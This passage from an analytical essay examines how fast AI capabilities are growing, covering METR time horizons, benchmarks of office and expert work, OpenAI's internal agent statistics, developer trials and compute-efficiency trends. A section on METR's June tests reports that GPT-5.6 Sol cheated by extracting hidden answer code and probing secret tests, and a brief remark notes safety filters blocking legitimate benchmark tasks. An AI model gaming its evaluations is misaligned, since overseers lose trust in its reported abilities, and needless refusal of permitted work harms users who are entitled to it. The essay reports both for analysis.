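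The best models crossed this easy stretch between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An average growth rate measured from 2024 includes that crossing, so it is a poor guide to growth among longer tasks. However, horizons kept growing quickly afterward, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6.

The ECI offers a partial check. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, describes a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At Epoch's rate of 14 points a year, that makes 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months. The conversion is based on models that METR has tested, so it cannot confirm the length of any horizon, but the annual gain in ECI points comes from a much wider set of tests. Those tests still favour certain kinds of work, and Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have accelerated as much on tasks whose answers are harder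 to check as it has in programming and mathematics.

The evidence for a doubling time that keeps shrinking is weak. METR compared an exponential curve with a straight line and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date, and found the exponential fitted much better. The comparison only included models up to March 2025, before most of the fast growth. Since then, the estimated doubling time has risen from 89 days on TH1.1 to about 110 days in the November update. The two estimates come from different tasks, so they do not establish a slowdown, but if the doubling time were still shrinking, the later estimate should have been shorter.

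### Tasks longer than a working day

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it completes. The best models now fail few of the tasks in TH1.1. Suppose that in the earlier example a stronger model succeeds in all six runs at the 15-minute and one-hour tasks, five at the four-hour task and four at the 16-hour task. The fitted horizon is 26 hours, longer than any task the model attempted. One more success on the 16-hour task would raise it to 81 hours. METR has many more tasks than this example, but only a few affect the upper end of its curve.

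Lee reports that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left METR with little basis for setting an upper limit on its ability. David Rein of METR wrote of the result, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

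In June cheating made the problem worse. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out about the secret tests that would decide its score. METR calculated three horizons from the same runs:

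| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | |

The highest value is about 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, scoring rules alone account for a year and a half of apparent progress.

Each rule has a defect. Counting a cheating run as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the upper limit of that interval exceeds five years of full-time work.

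METR considered none of the three a robust measurement. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based partly on scores OpenAI shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Sol's result therefore adds little independent evidence about the trend. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions in response.

METR's November update addressed the shortage of hard tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents tests of public models on work relevant to AI research, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reports that the update includes tasks that are more open-ended than those in the original suite, and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer. The update also includes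 tasks that require judgement, on which models did worse.

According to Faisal, the length of task that frontier models can finish is still doubling roughly every 3.6 months, and GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a working week. If that means 40 hours, that length grew 3.3-fold in the seven months between Opus 4.6 and Astra, doubling about every four months. This is only a rough check on Faisal's rate, because METR measured the two models on different tasks and the value for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain. Naam reports that Todd similarly estimated, using Anthropic's internal capability index, that the most powerful available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

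Adding longer tasks lets METR measure longer time horizons, but human times for those tasks are harder to obtain. A single attempt at a month-long task costs a month of an expert's pay, and METR would need several attempts to learn how much people differ. Even in TH1.1, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, which matter most for the newest models, and relied on estimates for the other 26.

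### Success half the time and success almost every time

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar, because reliability has been generative AI's main weakness. He argues that Mythos exhausted METR's tasks only at that bar, and that the same suite would still have had plenty of room to measure it at 80% or 95%.

The gap between METR's 50% and 80% horizons supports him on the level of ability. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that when METR first tested Claude Opus 4.5, on the old suite, its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon was 27 minutes. GPT-5's horizons were 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes. In about three months, the 50% horizon had more than doubled, while the 80% horizon grew by only two minutes.

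METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates over longer periods, and it expects the same at higher levels of reliability. Later results support this claim for 80%. Naam puts Mythos's 80% horizon at about four hours, roughly nine times Opus 4.5's, although Mythos was tested on the newer suite. Nobody has comparable measurements at 99%. METR says those would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

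The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a simple explanation of why longer tasks are harder. In his model, an AI agent has the same chance of making a fatal error in each minute of a task, counted in human working time, so its success rate decays like a radioactive substance:

probability of success = 2^(−t/h)

A task twice as long gives the agent twice as many chances to fail, so doubling the horizon means halving the error rate per minute. Under this model, the 80% horizon should be 32% of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon should be about one seventieth of it. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to 14 minutes.

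Ord's formula, which assumes a constant error rate, doesn't match the published 80% horizons of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. Based on their 50% horizons, it predicts 80% horizons of 44 minutes for GPT-5 and 93 minutes for Opus 4.5, but METR measured 25 and 27 minutes. Both models failed more often on short tasks than the formula predicts. METR's logistic curve allows for this, and it also predicts more success on long tasks. For GPT-5, it predicts success on about 27% of eight-hour tasks, compared with 9% under a constant error rate.

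Repeated runs are further evidence against a single error rate. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had an independent 50% chance of success, six runs at the same task would all end the same way only about 3% of the time. Much of the failure near a model's horizon therefore comes from particular tasks it cannot do, not from bad luck accumulating over time. This is better for users than random failure in one respect, because they can learn which tasks to avoid.

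### Human times and the choice of tasks

Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He objects that the human completion times came from a small sample of people, whom he considers a biased selection of METR's peers, and that the tasks differ too much from real work.

Errors in human times affect horizons and doubling times differently. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every model's horizon would be too, and the line on METR's chart would move up without becoming steeper. A percentage error that grows with task length would change the slope, and therefore the doubling time.

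ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much uncertainty in the human completion times matters. METR averages the times from successful human attempts and treats the result as exact. The reanalysis accounts for the uncertainty from having few attempts and includes the failed ones. Counting failures lengthens the human times, which raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equal to about five months of progress. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

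He could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the human times for those tasks are too short compared with the rest, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows. The chart could instead overstate the growth if METR's experts overestimate how long the longest tasks take.

METR thinks its human times are probably longer than the same tasks would take in ordinary work. The people it pays start each task without background knowledge, like a new employee or a freelancer, while a professional usually knows the project already. Naam estimates that this makes the times up to ten times too long. If the length of task AI can finish doubles every four months, a tenfold error equals about 13 months of progress. Such an error could considerably change estimates of what a model can do for an employer today without changing the trend.

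Witkin cites ways the tasks differ from real work, which METR had listed in its own paper. A program must be able to score every task, which rules out most work that depends on value judgements. The AI never has to cooperate or compete with another agent. Few tasks require it to use a scarce resource efficiently, and in few does a single mistake have severe consequences. METR accepts that its tasks are "cleaner" than real work and says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do eight hours of an experienced professional's job.

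METR thinks the trend is informative despite this. In later work it found similar exponential growth in other fields, though the time horizons themselves were very different, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. AI could therefore have a time horizon of one working week in software and only minutes in another field. Naam also reports much shorter task lengths from companies' own use of AI. The time horizon is therefore better evidence of how fast models have improved at checkable software work than of how much work an employer could hand over to them.

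## Whether test results carry over to real work

Models have improved quickly at software tasks that a program can check, but most jobs also include other kinds of work. METR's original paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), began by noting that the real-world meaning of benchmark scores was unclear. AI companies have since begun to publish records of what agents complete for their own staff, so researchers can now compare test results with at least one kind of real work.

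### How a test task differs from a job

People who write a test have to decide in advance what counts as a finished task. They put everything the model needs in one place and usually supply a program that marks the answer. An employer rarely does any of this. Lee points out that workplace tasks are often connected to other tasks, that it may be unclear what needs doing, and that goals can change along the way. Colleagues may also disagree about whether the result is good.

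Even in programming, work can pass a test without being useful. METR found in a March 2026 note, listed in its *Progress Report* (2026), that many code changes that pass SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, would not go into the main version of the software. Automatic tests check whether code behaves correctly in certain cases, but the people who maintain a project also care whether they can read the code and whether it fits with the rest.

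Training probably widens the gap between test results and real work. Reinforcement learning needs many rewards, and a program that marks answers can supply them easily. Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that this approach has driven gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as when a scientist chooses a new research direction. Tasks that suit automatic marking are the easiest both to put in a benchmark and to train on, so benchmarks overrepresent the kinds of task that models have practised.

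Epoch AI found an acceleration in programming and mathematics, but not on WeirdML V2, where models work without external tools. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on that setup. But it had only about a year of earlier data for that benchmark, so it could easily have missed an acceleration.

According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), when progress is easy to verify, agents complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, such as rebuilding an existing program or looking for security holes. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement and at anticipating what an adversary would do. Cotra reports that by February agents had completed very precisely specified projects, such as writing a web browser, that would take people many weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than the agents' measured time horizons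 suggested. Time horizons can therefore understate how well AI does on exactly specified projects and overstate how well it does on others.

### Tests that imitate office and expert work

Some newer benchmarks include the messiness of real work. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis built from office projects lasting several weeks. A model has to find what it needs in thousands of emails, chat threads, meeting transcripts and data files. Claude Fable 5 came first but met every criterion on only 3% of the 91 tasks. On 31 tasks, no model scored above 50%.

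Weaker models missed relevant files or produced something unusable. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that can be found only by combining several sources. A client could probably use a report with one such omission, so 3% understates the value of the work. But somebody has to find the omission first, and that can require reading the same files.

*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) is a benchmark of expert work from the research firm SemiAnalysis. It covers eleven fields where they expect AI to earn the most money, including chip design, law, finance, biology and software engineering. The best model scores 12%, and nearly every model scores zero in finance and law. They built GDPx partly because AI companies still report scores on GDPval, a test of knowledge work that OpenAI released in September 2025. They think GDPval was designed before agents mattered and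 can no longer evaluate the best models.

Kan and colleagues set out to select tasks that current models solve less than a fifth of the time, so the 12% doesn't measure how much expert work AI can do. Safety filters also lowered the overall results of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra by sometimes interfering with tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment (making AI systems act as people intend). The zeros in finance and law are even less informative, because they show only that the tasks were too hard for nearly every model.

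### What agents complete at OpenAI

OpenAI's research staff use coding agents throughout the day, so the company's records cover tasks that somebody needed done. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), OpenAI sorts these tasks by the estimated time a person would have needed. It uses an AI classifier to judge whether the agent succeeded and excludes tasks whose outcome is uncertain. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

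The November sequel, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates how often agents complete tasks on their own. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate depends heavily on the kind of work. The second and fourth rows of this table come from the Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), and the other rows come from OpenAI's summary.

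| Task | Estimated success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring a training run | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching a training run | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

Rates differ less between broader categories. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure from August to October.

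The last row of the table is surprising because programming is one of the fields where models do best on tests. Code that runs finished models has to work with a lot of OpenAI's existing code, while code written for a benchmark task usually doesn't have to fit into a large codebase. The kinds of work may also differ in how long their tasks take, which would account for some of the spread.

The rise since March may not come from better models alone. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. Success would have risen faster than ability if researchers learned what agents are good at and delegated more of it, but more slowly if they began delegating harder tasks of the same length. According to OpenAI's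 September post, staff were delegating more high-level and longer tasks, which makes the second possibility plausible but doesn't rule out the first.

Some of the evidence does not depend on an AI classifier. OpenAI researchers now post fewer requests in one of the main channels for asking other teams for technical help, and the company knows of no other human-run channel that took over the traffic. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for troubleshooting experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Infobae also reports that 27 of 28 researchers in an internal poll would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024.

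An agent that fails half its tasks when working alone can evidently be valuable to an expert who notices the failures. But the time the expert spends reduces that value. TechRadar notes that work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct.

### Seven months of progress, fast or slow

OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, from 23% to 46%. The same change sounds slower when described as a fall in the failure rate from 77% to 54%. Neither percentage is a natural measure of ability. The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that a higher benchmark score usually shows that a model is better but not how much better, since a small step in score can correspond to a large step in capability or the reverse. A success rate also cannot exceed 100%, so a rate of 46% can double only once more.

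Converting success rates into task lengths avoids the ceiling. The last two rows of the table below come from fitting METR's logistic curve separately to each month's two success rates, with the two ranges treated as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| Measure | March 2026 | October 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% | 2-fold |
| Success, 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% | 2.7-fold |
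| Length completed half the time | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6-fold |
| Length completed 80% of the time | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

On this rough calculation, the 50% horizon at OpenAI doubled every five months, not much slower than on METR's tests, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. The two rows differ because success rose by a larger factor on the longer tasks, which made the October curve flatter. Agents improved much more on hard tasks, where they had mostly failed, than they did in reliability on easy ones.

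The 80% row is less reliable than the 50% row because it extends the curve to tasks much shorter than those used to produce the figures. If March's 13% had been 14%, the March value in the 80% row would be nine minutes, and the horizon would have almost doubled. The same change would affect the 50% row much less.

The 50% horizon matters to a company that can easily check and discard bad work, because one good result in two attempts may be worth having. Someone who wants to stop supervising an agent needs a success rate well above 80%. OpenAI's data are consistent with fast progress for users who check the work and slow progress for those who want to stop supervising.

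### Naam's comparison of tests with work

Ramez Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that the well-known charts of AI progress badly overstate what AI does in practice. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google, which released similar data with Gemini 4 Argon. He compared these figures with METR-style horizons that he derived from ECI scores, using the rule of thumb that five points equal one doubling. Those horizons were roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, or 33 and 41 times as long.

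Naam raised OpenAI's figure in the models' favour because some tasks fail when a researcher asks for something ambiguous or impossible, or when a tool breaks. He says the uncertainty in this adjustment does not much change his overall conclusions.

His test-based figures are less secure. The highest 80% horizon he cites from METR's chart is about four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, so nine hours is an extrapolation beyond anything on that chart.

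The two sides of the comparison may also measure human time differently. METR's human times may be up to ten times too long for people who already know the project. If OpenAI's estimates assume such people, the same work counts as a much shorter task at OpenAI than at METR. Naam accepts the tenfold figure and correctly replies that his gaps are larger, but dividing them by ten leaves 3.3-fold and 4.1-fold gaps, which equal seven or eight months of progress if horizons double every four months.

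The size of the gap between tests and work also depends on the success rate chosen. METR's November update put GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon at about a working week, some 18 times the 2.2 hours calculated above for OpenAI's own tasks. The gap is smaller at 50% than at 80% but large at both, and differences in how people estimate how long a task would take a human could account for more than half of it on a logarithmic scale.

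Naam's more important claim is that the gap between test results and real work is widening. Naam bases this on OpenAI's 80% horizon, which grew far more slowly from June to October than an extension of METR's chart implies. If that continued, test results would become a steadily worse guide to real work. A constant 33-fold gap would only cause a delay of five doublings, or 20 months at four months each, so agents would do in real work at the end of 2030 what tests had shown in spring 2029.

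Four months is a short record on which to base such a conclusion. METR's 80% horizon also stalled in late 2025, between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and then grew about ninefold within months. Google's data cover a single period, so they contain no trend. Changes in what researchers delegate could also have slowed the apparent growth.

Richard Hanania, a commentator who regards AI as a normal technology, has used Naam's chart to answer a critic who expects very capable AI soon because METR's horizons, the ECI and similar measures have grown exponentially. The chart supports Hanania's point about how far AI's performance on real work lags behind its test results. It is much weaker evidence that progress on real work is not exponential, since the 50% horizon from the same company more than doubled in seven months.

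### Developers with and without AI

A success rate leaves out the time people spend writing instructions, waiting and repairing the result. A randomised trial can include this time by randomly assigning whether a developer may use AI on each task and comparing the total times. METR ran such a trial in 2025, covering 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 tasks, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). Using the AI models of early 2025 slowed the developers down. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*, a brief secondary summary, puts the slowdown at 19%.

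Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from the same months, had a time horizon of an hour on METR's tests. A model could therefore complete many hour-long tasks alone and still hinder an expert who knew the project.

METR then started a larger study, with around 40 developers and about 300 completed tasks by November 2025. In its report for December to February, METR concluded that more recent models do speed developers up materially, but that the study's method had become unreliable. Some developers declined to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to speed up that work and did not want to risk having to do it without AI.

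This kind of selection hides part of the benefit. Suppose a developer's tasks would all take the same time without AI, and AI halves the time for half of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves 25% of the total time. If the developer withholds from the study half of the tasks that AI would help with, the measured saving falls to about 17%.

Many developers now also run several agents at once, each on a different task. A developer who runs three tasks side by side for three hours might record three hours for each, or nine in total, so measuring the time per task would miss most of the gain.

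The change from a slowdown to a speedup within about a year is good evidence that gains on tests have carried over to practical programming. METR's results do not establish how large the speedup is, and faster programming need not produce better software or research at the same rate. OpenAI has recorded more code and more experiments per researcher in 2026, but its computing power also grew. The company warns that a failure at any stage, from designing an idea to catching bugs and adding the change to a main training run, can hold up the whole process.

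### Tasks that need judgement

METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, tested models on parts of AI research that a program cannot score. Newsroom America describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

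Designing evaluations is a routine part of AI research, so the first result is direct evidence about whether AI could take over that work. It is also consistent with OpenAI's low success rate for building training and evaluation environments. But usefulness to METR's staff is a high standard, and many proposals from human researchers might also fail to meet it. A pass-or-fail verdict also doesn't show improvement below the threshold, and neither do the zeros in GDPx.

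Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who is joining the University of California, Berkeley, welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. He said a fuller understanding will take much more work.

### Whether mathematics previews AI research

AI's weak judgement would matter less if AI research required little judgement. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) makes roughly this argument in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. In three years, models went from unreliable addition to results on famous open problems, and he expects similar progress in AI research. He argues that a long list of settled conjectures has limited value to mathematicians because they mainly want to understand concepts, whereas AI companies want training methods that work, whether or not anyone can explain why. He concludes that patient searching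 and the ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields should be worth more in AI research than in mathematics.

Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which researchers published in 2017. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks someone could have invented it two years earlier, because many people already knew about attention, its central mechanism. A tireless searcher might have found the combination sooner. But the example relies on hindsight, because in 2015 the same searcher would have faced many other combinations of known ideas and needed a way to choose which to test.

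Toby Ord makes a related objection about mathematics. Patel quotes him as seeing very little evidence that AI can "ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematical enquiry". Proving a given statement is only part of a mathematician's work, and it is the part that a computer can check. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities. He was referring to OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, which still needed outside confirmation. The Riemann proof a week later is better support for his reply, although a mathematician steered Claude towards the approach.

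Ord and Patel largely agree about what current AI can do, but differ over how much of a field can advance without good questions. OpenAI's staff provide some direct evidence on this. According to Infobae, the company's pretraining researchers credited people with every idea they considered central to GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers working on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. These are recollections from a few people, but they suggest that ideas came mostly from humans while AI did more of the execution.

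The two fields also differ in how hard it is to check an answer. Lean can check a finished proof, so no one has to trust its author. To check a new training method, researchers have to train a model, and a small improvement may be due to chance. A method that helps a small model may not help a large one, so the most important checks are on large models, which take the most computing power to train.

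METR has tested AI on a research problem that resembles mathematics as closely as possible. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a language model in the shortest time on standard hardware. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 recorded improvements since May 2024 cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR estimated that each further 1% of speed takes people about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500. Interviews with two leading contributors showed that most of this time went into ideas that failed.

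Six AI models then tried to improve on the March 2026 record, which was already highly optimised, with up to $10,000 each for computing and running costs. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. METR estimates that people would have gained about 4% by spending the full $10,000. The apparent gains of two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, turned out to be noise. The project's maintainer thought that about 70% of the AI-generated ideas could in principle go into the project, though many were not very original.

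METR defines the expenditure horizon as the budget below which AI achieves more improvement than people and above which people achieve more. The six models' horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, so even with a precise and checkable goal, persistence stopped producing results fairly early. This counts against Patel's analogy as a description of AI research in mid-2026. It is weaker evidence about late 2026, because the test did not include GPT-6 Astra or its successors, and METR's human cost estimate is very uncertain. AI's results in mathematics were also modest until shortly before the famous proofs, so repeating the speedrun with the newest models would be a fairer test of whether AI research is following the same pattern.

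## What has driven the pace and what could slow it before 2031

Premise 2 requires the causes of recent AI progress to last until 2030. The main ones are computing power for training, more efficient methods, reinforcement learning, computing time per answer, and the software around models. Some of these can grow every year for as long as someone pays for them, while others give a company a large one-time gain.

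### Training compute and efficiency

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), it has grown fivefold a year for frontier language models since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. The cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year, and the performance of AI chips per dollar has risen about 1.49-fold a year since 2023. The product of these two rates is 5.2, close to the measured growth in compute.

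Part of the extra money has paid for longer training runs. Epoch AI found that training time has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It argues that runs longer than about nine months make no economic sense, and frontier models should reach that limit around 2027. If companies then added chips no faster than before, annual growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to 3.6-fold.

The fivefold rate may also be out of date. Epoch has little data on closed models after early 2025, and the largest training run it knows of was for Grok 4, a model from July 2025 that took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train.

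Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of compute yields. It triples if researchers need only a third as much compute to reach last year's level. Training compute multiplied by efficiency is called effective compute. If compute grows fivefold in a year and efficiency threefold, the new model should be as capable as one trained with last year's methods and 15 times last year's compute. Four years at that rate would multiply effective compute by about 50,000, while the efficiency gains alone would multiply it by 81. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses slower growth in hardware, multiplying 1.5 by 2.5 by 3 and rounding down to tenfold a year.

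Estimates of efficiency growth range from about threefold to sixtyfold a year, partly because researchers measure different things. The usual figure of threefold comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, inferred a rate of 3.5 from METR's time horizons. *The Price of Progress* (2025) uses the price of running a model rather than the compute needed to train it. The price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen fivefold to tenfold a year. Better algorithms account for about threefold a year, after removing the effects of cheaper chips and competition between companies. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes the interval for this threefold estimate.

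The sixtyfold estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI looked at which models from 2023 to 2025 reached each level of capability with the least compute.

| Estimate | What researchers hold fixed | Gain per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Performance after pretraining | 3-fold | 1.5–64 |
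| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizon | 3.5-fold | 2–37 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Capability across many benchmarks | 6-fold | 2–50 |
| *The Price of Progress* | Score on a science test, open models only | 3.2-fold | 1.5–6.8 |
| MIRI | Score on a combined index | 16- to 60-fold | 2–200, for the next year |

MIRI's figure describes how fast developers catch up to a level someone else has already reached. They can do this by distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of its training compute. But someone has to train the larger model first, so distillation reduces the compute needed to match existing capabilities without advancing the frontier much.

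Small samples also produce strange results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the compute. At that rate, training efficiency would improve by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 opinion essay, gives a best guess of tenfold a year for all kinds of training, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. The evidence supports "several times a year" much better than any particular number.

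### Whether efficiency can grow without compute

Multiplying five by three assumes that the two numbers are independent. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a reason to doubt this. In its experiments, the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design grew with compute. By Epoch AI's account, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶.

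At 2023 compute levels, the switch to transformers accounts for 72% of the measured gain in training efficiency on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Innovations that help equally at every scale made training only 2.6 times as efficient over about 11 years, or 9% a year.

If those results hold for frontier models, companies got much of their efficiency by applying more compute to a few old ideas. Efficiency growth would then slow when compute growth slows. In the example above, a freeze on training compute would cut the yearly gain from 15-fold to somewhere closer to 1.1-fold than to threefold.

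That is an extreme case, and the evidence for it is thin. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, so the results for 2023 extrapolate across five orders of magnitude. The study also took its figure for improvements in data from other research and left out training after pretraining. Companies have replaced much of their raw web text with filtered and synthetic data, and they spend billions of dollars on data, including practice tasks for reinforcement learning. According to the Epoch essay, capabilities rose in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

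### Ord's case that cheap reinforcement learning is ending

Reinforcement learning helped produce the reasoning models behind the faster progress since 2024. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Ord argued that companies had got most of this gain by starting from almost nothing.

Ord began with two charts that OpenAI published of how o1, its first reasoning model, scored on a school mathematics contest. The score rose from about 20% to 80% when the model used 100 times as much compute to answer, but only from about 33% to 66% when it was trained with 100 times as much reinforcement learning. Ord concluded that raising the score from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would take 10,000 times as much. OpenAI's results for the next model, o3, roughly fitted the same slope.

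Such increases were affordable because reinforcement learning was at first a tiny part of the cost of training. The table applies Ord's reasoning to a model whose pretraining costs one unit.

| Cost of reinforcement learning | Total training cost | Rise in total from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 9% |
| 1 | 2 | 82% |
| 10 | 11 | 450% |

Each row has ten times as much reinforcement learning as the one before and should bring a similar improvement. A chart xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 suggested the model had reached the third row. Ord thought the other leading companies were close behind. He expected perhaps one more jump beyond GPT-5, after which companies would depend on letting models compute for longer. Companies pay for that extra computation every time a model is used, whereas they pay for training once.

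Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but disputes the slope. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of the o1 charts, and Ord had few data points. Better methods can also change the slope. In one published comparison, a newer reinforcement-learning method gained more than twice as much from extra compute as an older one, though at a much smaller scale than o1.

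The reply also points out that the cost of a given capability falls over time. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) to solve 27% of a set of hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell roughly threefold in eight months, equivalent to fivefold a year. At the fastest rate Epoch considers plausible, a task that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it would cost $500 two years later. Benchmarks may exaggerate this trend, because distilled models tend to do better on them than in other uses.

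Progress did not slow in the year after Ord wrote. The top ECI score rose from GPT-5's 150 to 174 in 15 months, somewhat faster than the usual 14 points a year. This is evidence against gains from compute ending soon, but not against his arithmetic, because companies do not publish how much reinforcement learning they use. They may have achieved the gains in other ways. Todd noted that Claude Mythos Preview cost users about five times as much as its predecessor, which suggests a model about five times as large. An unusually big increase in training compute makes capabilities arrive earlier, but a company cannot repeat it every few months.

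### Compute while answering, and tools

A company that lets its models compute for longer needs enough chips to serve every customer. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing power of the chips grew 2.6-fold.

Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply, according to the June issue of *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* forecasts that a shortage will raise the price of the most capable models, especially for agents that work through long documents and histories, and that everyday users will move to smaller models.

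Ord objects in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that charts of task length leave out what the work costs. A model that finishes a week-long task for more than a person's weekly pay has passed a technical milestone, but few employers would use it. Epoch again answers that the price soon falls after release. That helps employers who can wait a year, but not those whose work needs the newest model.

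Gains from tools and other software around a model have no growth rate comparable to that of compute. Davidson and colleagues estimated in 2023 that individual improvements made after pretraining were equivalent to using 5 to 30 times as much training compute. These gains are large, but a company can get the gain from giving its model a web browser only once, so continued growth from this source requires new ideas.

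### Money

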